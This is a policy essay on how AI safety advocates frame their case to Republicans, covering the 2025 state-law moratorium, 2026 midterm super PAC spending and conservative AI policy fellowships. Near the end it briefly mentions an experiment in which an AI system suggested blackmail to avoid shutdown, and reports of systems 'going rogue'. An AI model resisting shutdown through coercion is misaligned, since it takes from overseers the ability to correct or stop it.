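Partial adoption also helps less in AI safety than in clean energy. Capturing all the carbon dioxide from half of a country's coal plants cuts coal emissions by roughly half, but the risk of an AI disaster may fall by much less if only half of the leading laboratories use a method that keeps their systems under control, because one careless laboratory could cause a disaster. Voluntary measures are therefore better suited to common problems, such as bad medical advice, than to disasters.

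The comparison with clean energy favors the innovation approach in one respect, because engineers knew how to measure a power plant's emissions long before Congress voted on a cap, while researchers are still working out how to tell whether an advanced AI system is safe. Until they do, a law can't require a reliable safety test. Funding research on evaluation could make later rules possible, provided the people who supported the research are willing to support the rules too.

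The table sorts seven policies by how well they fit the two framings. The entries are judgments based on what each policy would do, not on polling of Republicans.

| Policy | Innovation framing | National-strength framing | Risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for alignment research | Fits well | Fits well | Loss of control, accidents |
| Funding for evaluation | Fits well if testing is voluntary | Fits well, especially for tests related to weapons | Finds all three kinds of risk but does not fix them |
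| Laboratory security | Fits fairly well, since it protects inventions | Fits very well | Theft, and misuse by the thieves |
| Chip export controls | Fits poorly, since companies lose sales | Disputed | Misuse by foreign governments |
| Required audits | Fits poorly | Fits if the audits concern security | All three, if auditors can demand changes |
| Conditions on release | Fits poorly | Fits only for models with military or criminal uses | Misuse and accidents after release |
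| A pause in development | Conflicts with it | Conflicts with it unless rivals also stop | Loss of control, and the other risks from new systems while it lasts |

The policies at the top of the table are mostly public spending, and those at the bottom are requirements. National-strength framing supports more of the policies near the bottom than innovation framing does, because conservatives have long accepted government control over military secrets. But it works best when the danger comes from a foreign thief or army, and it gives lawmakers less reason to worry about an American company losing control of its own system.

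### Opposite ways to win the race

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that Republicans agree on "winning the AI race" without agreeing on what it means. Leicht, in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, describes four kinds of victory:

- Military victory, in which the government takes over the most advanced development and uses it to gain decisive military superiority.
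- Diplomatic victory, in which American companies stay ahead and the government uses access to their technology to win concessions from other countries.
- Economic victory, in which American companies sell as much as they can around the world.
- Cultural victory, in which American models are so cheap and common that most of the world runs on them, and American values spread along with them.

Conservatives have cited American leadership in AI both to support restrictions on chip exports and to remove them. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to build the most capable AI systems, and American companies control much of the technology. The Biden administration restricted exports of these chips through its diffusion framework, and many observers on the right approved because the restrictions would help the United States keep its lead. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser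 on AI, scrapped the framework and said that he, too, was trying to win the race.

Biden's policy fits the diplomatic version of victory, and Leicht thinks the economic version best explains Sacks's policy. A conservative who came to AI policy to help the country beat China could have worked sincerely on either side. Similarly, ClearPath and the American Energy Alliance had both invoked China while disagreeing about subsidies.

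Chip controls may also be less secure than their place in national-security politics suggests. In a later essay, Leicht says Trump's technology advisers resisted calls for stricter export controls on China. He doubts that removing those advisers would bring back the restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, because the company has its own strong relationships with the White House and matters so much to the stock market.

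Critics' deeper objection to race language is that it makes caution look like losing. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival when it finds a flaw that will take three months to fix. Someone who thinks second place would be a national disaster sees the repair as giving up half the lead, while someone who thinks the flaw could make the system uncontrollable would wait, since that would be a disaster whichever country built it. The more an advocate stresses the danger of coming second, the harder it is to argue for the repair.

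The Trump administration's early record partly supports this objection. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) describes Republican AI policy as laissez-faire, "all in the service of 'beating China.'" But free-market Republicans backed by technology investors might have opposed regulation even without a Chinese rival, so the race with China may have been only a convenient justification.

The best reply is that security concerns have led to controls that safety arguments alone did not. Biden's chip restrictions are one example. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the Trump administration has also put export controls on models it considers dangerous. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Leicht credits the administration's AI Action Plan with covering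 some safety topics, though he says it falls short of safety advocates' standards.

A longer lead can also leave time for caution. If chip controls put the laboratory 12 months ahead instead of six, it can spend three months on the repair and still be well ahead. But it could also spend those months building a more powerful system, and the race gives it no reason to choose the repair. AE Studio's argument about sovereignty does give it a reason, because on that view an uncontrolled American system is a defeat. The argument persuades only people who already believe a company could lose control of its AI.

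### The populist right and the moratorium

Populist conservatives, by contrast, distrust large technology companies and want restraints on AI to protect families, workers or faith. Their biggest success came in the summer of 2025, during the debate over the budget law that also cut the wind and solar credits.

The House version of that law included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which drew little attention until the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter asking the U.S. Senate to remove it. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that she wanted Texas to regulate lightly and not inhibit innovation, but also that "we don't beta-test on our kids."

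Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, supported Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" in their letter to congressional leaders but opposed the moratorium because it took away states' power to protect their citizens. Paxton and the governors endorsed innovation and national strength as goals while rejecting the policy the industry wanted.

Republicans had enough votes to pass the budget without Democrats, but Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Ted Cruz of Texas, who supported the moratorium, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and add some exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others complained to Blackburn's office. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to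 1 to do so.

The margin overstates the opposition, because senators already knew the moratorium would fail when they voted. Leicht adds that the "tech right", his term for the technology investors and officials allied with Trump, had stopped fighting for it once it drew public attention. Still, by talking about children and states' rights, the populists helped stop a policy that a Republican House had passed and the industry wanted.

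The moratorium's defeat let states keep regulating, but it didn't require any company to test a model. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one. Miller and Morris write in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون* that since the vote, Trump's allies in the White House have spent a year obstructing AI safety bills in Republican-led states.

### Faith, work and data centers

Two months after the Senate vote, about 1,200 people registered for the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a gathering of nationalist politicians and writers that had helped JD Vance become well known. Hawley spoke there about AI and unemployment. In a session on AI and the American soul, a psychology professor argued that AI far more intelligent than humans would ruin everything conservatives cared about.

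The professor put the risk of human extinction first, but said many people seemed oddly unconcerned when he raised it, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said students would stop learning, husbands would no longer be breadwinners, young people would prefer artificial partners to marriage, and AI developers would treat their creation as a god. He asked for strict regulations and treaties to stop the development of such AI systems everywhere. He responded to worries about China by saying that the two countries were racing toward a cliff.

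His speech contrasts with ClearPath's approach because he changed the message without weakening the policy. He presented a global ban, which fits neither innovation nor national-strength framing, as a defense of family, nation and faith. He reported that the audience asked good questions and conservative media followed up, but his account has the same weakness as AE Studio's report of its meetings.

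Some people in AI safety were uneasy about the speech. One critic supported warning conservatives about AI but thought it manipulative to appeal to fears of atheism and genetic engineering that the professor might not share. The professor replied that he was now an agnostic and did not oppose modest genetic selection, but rejected replacing humanity with machines. Such appeals raise a practical problem as well as a moral one, because listeners may stop trusting a messenger if they later find that he doesn't share their beliefs.

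Not all religious conservatives want a ban. In a May 2025 letter to the White House, a group of Christian ministers said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" rather than slow down. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that evangelical concern came from a belief that God had given humans a special place that nothing else should take.

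Humans First tried to turn such feelings into a movement. The Center for AI Safety, a research and policy group with ties to effective altruism, helped create it and gave it a loan. Humans First launched publicly in March 2026 with separate coalitions for the left and the right. Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the rally before the January 6 attack on the Capitol, led the conservative side on Steinhauser's recommendation. In April the group became purely conservative, with Kremer as chair. She said activists on each side would not trust an organization tied to the other.

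Conservative critics said the group was effective altruism in disguise. They pointed to the loan and to the money the Center for AI Safety had received from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation backed by a co-founder of Meta. Kremer answered that she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier. Transformer, which reported the dispute, gets most of its funding from the same foundation. The new label did not satisfy the critics, and some free-market conservatives disliked Kremer's history more than the money.

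Humans First also shows how a populist appeal can change what people are recruited to do. In July 2026 it joined a protest in New Jersey against a planned data center. Transformer's reporter talked to several of the more than 30 protesters, who knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Stopping a data center may satisfy neighbors worried about noise or electricity bills, but the company can build elsewhere, and the models do not become any safer. The populist method could produce Republicans who oppose data centers but have no view on testing AI, much as ClearPath's method risks producing Republicans who support reactors but oppose emissions limits.

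Leicht doubts that populists would be reliable allies for safety advocates. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill with safety proposals, but Leicht says lawmakers can propose such bills without having to govern. He expects that populists would concentrate on jobs and restrict useful technology if they gained control of AI policy. He favors a deal between safety advocates and the tech right, so his warning supports his own strategy. But he is right that a senator who opposes AI companies over jobs might lose interest if the companies promised to protect jobs.

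Leicht also gives a reason to recruit conservatives that doesn't depend on which message works. He suggests that officials such as Sacks attack effective altruists more than critics worried about jobs or children because those critics include powerful Republicans, while effective altruists have no Republican senators among them. If he is right, even a few established conservatives working on AI risk could make it politically riskier to dismiss the subject. But they would have to be convincing as conservatives. Leicht complains that much advice to the right amounts to "reluctantly making left-wing policy while obsequiously waving American flags."

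### What surveys show

Republican voters already seem to worry about AI without a special message. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Kremer cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 77 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails. Transformer reports both results.

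Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people online that January. Sixty-nine percent thought AI would be mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans, while 17 percent thought it would be mostly beneficial. Fifty-seven percent said AI was advancing too fast, and 2 percent said too slowly.

ClearPath had to work around a large party divide over climate change. These surveys show hardly any divide among voters over AI, so avoiding talk of danger could mean giving up an argument that many Republicans already accept. The divide is greater among politicians, whose donors and party leaders may oppose regulation, and voters could still follow their party's politicians. In Van Boven's experiment, people preferred whatever their own party had proposed, so some Republicans may become less enthusiastic about AI rules as more Democrats campaign on them.

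Concern about AI can also mean many things. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking about jobs, chatbots' effects on children, or the loss of human control. People who agree on "guardrails" may also want different things, because the word covers anything from parental controls to requiring a license to build advanced models.

Like ClearPath's polls, these surveys measured existing opinions, not the effect of a message. An experiment could randomly assign Republicans to hear an argument for AI safety based on either innovation or the danger of losing control of AI, then ask whether they support research funding and required testing. If the innovation argument raised support for the funding but not the testing, it would build support for only part of AI safety policy. The experiment could also vary the speaker and check whether any effect lasted after participants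 heard an AI company argue that testing would help China.

### Two networks in the midterms

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political network, also uses the language of innovation. This group of super PACs wants light regulation and one national set of rules that would override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, the group's strategist Zac Moffatt said the country could keep leading the world in AI "by embracing innovation and advancing responsible policies."

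Some safety advocates say the same thing. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors safeguards. He also co-founded Public First, the rival network, which supports stricter regulation and has received money from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Because both sides praise innovation, lawmakers still have to ask what each wants the law to require.

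Each network has a Republican and a Democratic arm. NDTV Profit published these totals soon after the November 2026 election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Public First's spending figure comes from the group itself.

| Network | Position on regulation | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 (59 percent) | NDTV Profit |
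| Leading the Future | Lighter | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85 percent) | NDTV Profit |

The totals are larger than the $79 million that an independent tracker counted for AI super PACs, which Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The tracker covered only House and Senate races, so it excluded the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida.

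Leading the Future's higher win rate is misleading because it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates were certain to win, its 41 victories would include only one of the eight races in doubt. Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. That count is weaker evidence about AI because cryptocurrency companies supplied most of the money.

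Leading the Future made its largest general-election bet on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the race. Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier.

The most expensive fight between the networks had been in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

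### Why the results cannot isolate a framing effect

After the election Carson declared "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Miller and Morris report that three conservatives who had wanted Republicans to regulate AI before the election drew similar lessons. Steinhauser said the party should send the technology executives back to Silicon Valley, and Kremer said Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their voters. Janet Kelly, a Virginia Republican who leads the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favors regulation, said voters expected very fast action.

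Inflation and the war in Iran make these results as hard to interpret as the solar coalition's. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Vice President Vance said Iran was a large part of the reason for the defeat, according to The New Arab's *A week after US midterms, progressives are still celebrating historic wins* (2026). In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, Republican technology consultant Evan Swarztrauber ranked the war above AI as a cause, though he thought the party's ties to technology companies had not helped.

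The results for pro-regulation Republicans fit this explanation. Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* likewise reports that a committee affiliated with Public First had supported several losing Republicans. If voters had mainly punished opposition to AI rules, Republicans who favored such rules should have done better. But the networks chose which candidates to support, and the two groups of Republicans may have differed in other ways.

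In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, but a direct question can inflate the answer, as it can in polls on energy. Communities voted against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The Cato Institute cautions in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of the restrictions were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Cato, a free-market think tank, opposes a national ban, but its description of the measures is a good reason not to treat them as a single verdict on AI.

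Candidates were also less clearly divided than the networks' slogans suggested. Donalds, whom Leading the Future had supported, endorsed state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. Public First's advocacy arm included him in a $15 million campaign for Republicans who had backed guardrails, along with Hawley and two other senators, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Both networks could therefore count Donalds as a success. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, also called for federal guardrails.

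*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. Most races therefore had little AI advertising to evaluate in November. A network could test its messages in a Republican primary much as Goldberg tested his videos, by running ads about American innovation in some zip codes, ads about the danger of uncontrolled AI in others, and neither in the rest. Only a roll-call vote in Congress would then show whether the winning candidate supported anything more than research funding.

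## 2025 to 2026: training conservatives to work on AI risk

Aides will draft most of whatever Congress does about AI after the 2026 election, and few of them work on the subject full time. In October 2026, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was looking for a fellow to work only on AI policy in his House office. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found no other House member recruiting personal staff for AI alone.

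Samuel Hammond directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center think tank in Washington. He sees a "dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right." Aides tell him their bosses want to do something on AI but have given them no other direction, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

### The Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship

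The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) says it aims to help policymakers become "more effective stewards of innovation" (*About Us*). In early 2025 it announced the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, a part-time program to help people develop AI policies "rooted in conservative principles" (*Quarterly Update Q1 2025*). The first group met for six weeks, from June 13 to July 25.

Later groups met for eight weeks. FAI took 20 fellows in early 2026 and another 20 that summer, and set a deadline of October 30 for the group that starts in early 2027.

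The fellows keep their jobs. They attend eight weekly 90-minute sessions, held over lunch or in the evening, and read for up to an hour before each one. They also go on a retreat from a Friday evening to a Sunday afternoon. Each fellow has a mentor and writes a two-page policy memo or does a similar project. FAI pays for meals and the retreat and offers a $1,500 stipend.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) now calls the program the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* and invites applications from congressional aides, executive branch officials, think tank researchers and technology workers who want to move into policy. Applicants need no technical background. FAI looks for serious interest in the subject and an ability to engage with competing perspectives. It doesn't ask applicants to be worried about AI or to support any particular policy.

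The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, the earlier description, set out four guiding questions:

- What would a conservative vision for AI policy look like?
- How does the technology work, and where is it going?
- How can the United States keep its lead over China?
- What should policymakers do about privacy, copyright and lost jobs?

The program covers six topics: an overview of AI, national security, energy, competition with China, the labor market, and "Safety & Family," which is about AI's effects on children and families. No topic is devoted to people losing control of advanced AI, though that could come up in the overview or the session on national security. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026), the fellows of early 2026 also heard about compute governance, meaning rules on access to the chips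 and data centers that AI needs.

FAI advertises more than ten speakers and names four: Hammond; Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir; Alexei Bulazel, who handles cyber policy at the National Security Council; and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. None of the four works for a group that campaigns for limits on AI.

FAI also lists the employers of 38 fellows from the first two groups. Fifteen worked in Congress, including three at the Senate Commerce Committee. Others worked at the White House, the State Department, the Heritage Foundation and Palantir. The list doesn't show whether the fellows took these jobs before or after the program, so it is weak evidence that the program placed them.

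Emerson Alden, a fellow in early 2026, appears on the list as a research intern at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). By that summer, according to FAI, Alden was a research fellow there and had co-written a paper on industrial robots. The job is in technology policy, but the paper is about manufacturing and supply chains rather than AI risk, and Alden already had a position at FAI.

It is unclear who pays for the fellowship. Open Philanthropy has supported FAI's work on AI risk. It gave FAI $552,500 (*Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*) and another $423,500 (*Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*), but neither grant description mentions the fellowship. Conservative critics attacked Humans First over money from Open Philanthropy, so FAI could face similar questions.

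### A new name

The program still had its old name in July 2026, when the third group was finishing. That fall, FAI was recruiting for it as the "Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship" and gave no reason for the change.

The most likely explanation is President Trump's push to rename AI. On September 22 he said official documents should call it "super intelligence" (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). About a week later he signed an order telling the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence." The order says the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order doesn't apply to private think tanks, but FAI changed the wording throughout its description of the program and even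 in Hammond's job title.

The six topics stayed the same. FAI also dropped "Conservative" from the name, but it still describes the program as being for conservative policy professionals. ClearPath had instead kept "conservative" and dropped "climate" when it renamed its own program.

The new name could confuse applicants, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that is better than humans at every mental task, the kind of system many people in AI safety fear most. Applicants might expect the eight weeks to focus on that danger and instead get a course on chips, power plants and jobs.

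### R Street and MATS

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, began a fellowship in 2025 that is open only to policy staff in the House and Senate. In 2026 the fellows met for two hours on each of six Thursday evenings. R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* describes the program as nonpartisan but with a "market-oriented lens." Its themes include competition, consumer choice and the danger of picking winners and losers.

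R Street's sessions cover an introduction to AI, regulation, cybersecurity and national security, elections and free speech, energy, and public health. The session on cybersecurity and national security is the most likely to deal with severe harm. R Street says its approach can maximize both innovation and safety, which leaves open what it would recommend when the two conflict.

Hammond leads a research group at MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS's *FAI AI Team* suggests seven projects, including designing a system of independent auditors for AI companies, preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and keeping AI from concentrating power in too few hands. Another is "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement," so a MATS fellow could spend the program working out how to recruit conservatives.

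Applicants to Hammond's MATS group need to write well and know some economics and public policy, but they don't have to be conservative or hold any other political view. People who apply to MATS probably care about AI safety already, so the group may be better at teaching safety researchers about Republican politics than at bringing Republicans into the field.

| Program | Who can apply | Content on AI risk | Funder named | Placements published | Source |
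|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAI fellowship | Conservative policy professionals | No topic on loss of control, some misuse likely under national security | No | Employers only, without dates | Foundation for American Innovation |
| R Street fellowship | House and Senate policy staff | One of six sessions, on cybersecurity and national security | No | No | R Street Institute |
| Hammond's group at MATS | Good writers who know some policy and economics | At least three of seven suggested projects | No | No | MATS |

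The middle column is a judgment based on titles and short descriptions. In a session about national security, a speaker could spend an hour on loss of control or ignore it.

### What innovation framing could add

The most obvious advantage is a larger pool of applicants. "AI safety" has become a political label. Industry-backed super PACs call people in the field "doomers," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the newspaper that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, as the Trump administration does. A young Republican who hopes to work for that administration therefore has a reason to keep the phrase off a résumé.

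Some programs use the "AI safety" label anyway. In the first half of 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and the Aspen Institute ran a six-month, part-time policy fellowship devoted entirely to AI safety. Comparing its applicants' politics with those of FAI's applicants would give a first idea of how much the label matters, although the programs differ in other ways.

Innovation framing may also help fellows get permission from their employers. Government employees may have to ask an ethics office before accepting FAI's stipend, and FAI enforces attendance strictly, so a fellow needs a cooperative boss. A Republican chief of staff will probably approve a course on American leadership more readily than one on AI catastrophe. Since Trump's order, an executive branch official may even find it easier to use the name "Super Intelligence" in the request.

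Finally, graduates may have more credibility in Republican offices, where FAI has good connections. Michael Kratsios, a former FAI board member, became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025, and FAI's fellows have included aides to at least five Republican senators. If the sponsor matters for AI policy as it did in Van Boven's climate experiments, a proposal for testing AI models may get further coming from an FAI alumnus than from a safety group. But the aides to Republican senators already had credibility with their bosses before they applied.

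### How it could change who applies and what they work on

A program about competition with China and "energy dominance" will also attract people who want AI to develop faster. They may learn something about the risks, but the program could equally help them get jobs where they would oppose safety rules. People who worry mainly about losing control of AI may apply elsewhere.

The list of fellows suggests that at least some populist conservatives apply, though many distrust the companies whose executives come to speak and might stay away too. The fellows include an aide to Josh Hawley and the president of the Bull Moose Project, which has hosted an "America First Antitrust Forum." FAI also helped start A Future for the Family, a technology policy project for conservatives who worry about family life.

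Populists have other ways into the field. Littlejohn, in *Fighting for a Better Future*, describes a group chat of activists who helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The activists stayed in touch over the summer and met that September to plan for the next fight. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reports that Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform in October 2026 that included both measures. People who enter AI policy through a campaign have at least taken a side on one question about binding rules, which fellows don't have to do.

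The most serious worry is that fellows will hurt their career prospects if they discuss binding limits on AI companies. FAI's staff have mostly opposed such limits. Dean Ball, a senior fellow, argued for voluntary testing agreements instead of mandatory licenses. Another researcher, Blaine Dillingham, argued against a pause in AI development at a public debate in Chicago. In 2026 FAI also started Frontier Legal Defense, a project to protect AI and other new technologies from "government overreach." A fellow may write a memo in favor of licensing, but one who wants a job at FAI or a recommendation from a mentor there has some reason to choose another subject.

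FAI supports some mandates. In 2026 three of its experts led an open letter asking Congress to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and keep records, because AI could help someone build a biological weapon. The heads of major AI companies signed it. Experts at a group with "innovation" in its name were asking for a binding rule against AI risk, so the framing doesn't exclude such rules. But the duty would fall on DNA companies rather than on the AI companies whose leaders signed. FAI also supports export controls on chips, which fits the pattern in the previous section's policy table.

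FAI's ties to the AI industry make its independence harder to judge. Ball has joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures and remains a nonresident senior fellow at FAI. FAI has shown that it is willing to oppose a Republican administration, by filing a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Defense Department. It has not yet shown as clearly that it would oppose the leading AI companies on a safety rule they disliked.

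### Can recruits change their minds?

The best reply to these worries is that people's reasons for applying matter less than what they learn. An aide who joins to help beat China still has to study how AI works and where it is going. FAI also employs people who take extreme outcomes seriously. In *Updates from the AI Team*, Drayson writes that Vinny Pimpale studies what could happen as AI systems approach recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Pimpale has written that a gap in AI capabilities could endanger nuclear deterrence. In 2025 Hammond appeared on a panel called "How To Make AGI Not Kill Everyone" with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to predict that advanced AI will cause human extinction.

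This reply is plausible, and AE Studio reported something similar from its meetings with congressional aides. But technical study can make people either more or less worried. An aide may become alarmed on learning how little researchers understand about the inside of a model, or relax after seeing how often current systems make silly mistakes. FAI's 12 hours of weekly sessions also leave only about two hours for each topic, apart from the retreat.

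Asking fellows whether they had changed their minds would not be enough either, because events in 2026 could have worried an aide who never took a course. Tom's Hardware mentions numerous incidents that year in which AI systems went rogue.

### A hypothetical comparison of two advertisements

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose one organization advertises a fellowship on American leadership in AI and draws 100 people, 10 percent of whom later work on AI risk. Another advertises a fellowship on preventing AI disasters and draws 30 people, 40 percent of whom later work on AI risk. The first fellowship yields 10 people working on AI risk, and the second yields 12.

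The innovation-framed advertisement draws 100 people for every 30 the other draws, so it produces more successes whenever its success rate is more than 30 percent of the other's. Here it is 25 percent (10 to 40), so small changes are enough to reverse the order, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Innovation-framed | Risk-framed |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 12 |
| 13 percent of the innovation group work on AI risk | 13 | 12 |
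| The risk-framed advertisement draws only 20 people | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving out people who would have worked on AI risk anyway (4 and 9) | 6 | 3 |
| Each program has 20 places and fills them at random | 2 | 8 |

Luck could also reverse it. If the organizations repeated the exercise many times, with success rates still at 10 and 40 percent, the innovation-framed program would come out ahead about a quarter of the time.

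The fourth case may be the most important in practice. People who answer an advertisement about AI disasters are probably already looking for work on AI risk. The last case favors risk framing, because FAI admits only about 20 fellows at a time and extra applicants help little unless it can tell which of them will go on to work on AI risk. A larger pool contains more good candidates, but to identify them FAI would have to ask applicants about their plans and give weight to the answers.

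Talk of danger may not draw fewer people. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a YouTube video about an experiment in which an AI system suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until its maker, Drew Spartz, replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder." It then reached 10 million views. Alarm can clearly attract an audience, though watching a video is much easier than applying for a fellowship, and few of those viewers were Republican aides.

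A count of careers also doesn't measure influence. If two of the 10 people from the innovation-framed program join the committee that writes the main AI bill, they may have more influence than 12 people writing papers at think tanks. But they would matter much less if they could not recommend delaying a dangerous model without losing their jobs or allies. And if 20 of the program's other 90 people take jobs in AI policy and work against required testing, the program could reduce safety even though it added 10 people to the field.

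### Courses, trips and placements

FAI's fellowship is more like ClearPath's trips for aides than its year-long placements in Congress, because it mostly teaches people who already have jobs. It takes more time than a laboratory tour and requires fellows to write something. It also appears less selective about opinions than ClearPath's placements, since FAI asks for an open mind toward competing views rather than a commitment to its values.

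AI also has no good equivalent of the reactor tour. In 2026 FAI, the Center for a New American Security and the Horizon Institute for Public Service started the AI Policy Leadership Network for almost 40 people from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry. Its members traveled to San Francisco to meet leading AI developers, including businesses that safety laws would regulate. The nuclear companies that ClearPath took aides to meet, by contrast, were selling what ClearPath regards as the remedy. Having three organizers may add some balance, but the members also need to hear from critics of the AI developers.

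FAI and ClearPath also seem to be allies on energy. In early 2026, FAI's president, Zach Graves, published an article with Drew Bond and Jeremy Harrell, apparently the head of ClearPath, about using federal energy financing "to Win on Energy and AI." Their cooperation on building power for AI doesn't show whether ClearPath would support rules for the models.

Working in Congress provides experience that a course can't. TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices over 11 years, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One of them, Lars Erik Schonander, had briefed aides on technology while working for FAI, but he told Roll Call it "felt odd" to recommend policies without having worked on Capitol Hill. Through TechCongress, he spent a year with the Senate Small Business Committee under Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and helped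 write proposals to renew a large research program for small companies.

Placements also raise questions about independence. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that privately funded fellowships were broadly positive, but asked why Congress relied on the technology industry for expertise it could hire itself. Moran's new position partly addresses this concern, though one office can't provide expertise for the whole House.

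### The data that would settle the question

Programs like FAI's could collect most of the necessary information with a short survey and a few follow-up calls. They would need four kinds:

- **Applicants' earlier views.** Before choosing fellows, a program would ask every applicant how likely severe harm from AI is and whether the government should require testing. An outside researcher should keep the answers, so that applicants have no reason to write what the selectors want to hear.
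- **Later jobs.** FAI could add dates to its list of employers and say what each person works on. Alignment research and data center permits are both AI policy, but only the first is AI safety.
- **Retention.** The program would check after one, three and five years whether fellows still worked on AI risk.
- **Positions when safety and speed conflict.** Researchers would look at former fellows' memos, testimony and draft bills, and ask whether they would delay an American model to fix a serious flaw while a Chinese rival was catching up.

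TechCongress offers a rough benchmark for retention. Its founder, Travis Moore, says two-thirds of its graduates have moved into public service or nonprofits. That figure covers all kinds of technology policy and has no comparison group, so a program focused on AI risk could have a lower rate and still do more to reduce that risk.

The election will distort the results for FAI's first fellows. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The majority party controls most committee jobs, so many Republican aides will have to look for work in January 2027, however good their training was. Unsuccessful applicants from the same year face the same job market, so they are a better comparison than fellows from another year.

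A funder can publish its fellows' placements even if it is open about its interest in AI risk. Open Philanthropy did so for people it had supported through an earlier technology policy fellowship, and said the grants were part of its work on biosecurity and AI risk. Its list of employers, which lets outsiders check where fellows went, included the Brookings Institution and a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

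To test the framing, FAI could write two advertisements for the same fellowship, one about American leadership and one about preventing AI disasters. It could send each to a randomly chosen half of the Republican offices in Congress and choose fellows from both groups by the same standards. With 20 fellows at a time, FAI would need several years of results to learn much about their careers. It could learn much sooner from the applications whether the leadership advertisement drew more people, and whether those applicants would support any limits on AI companies.
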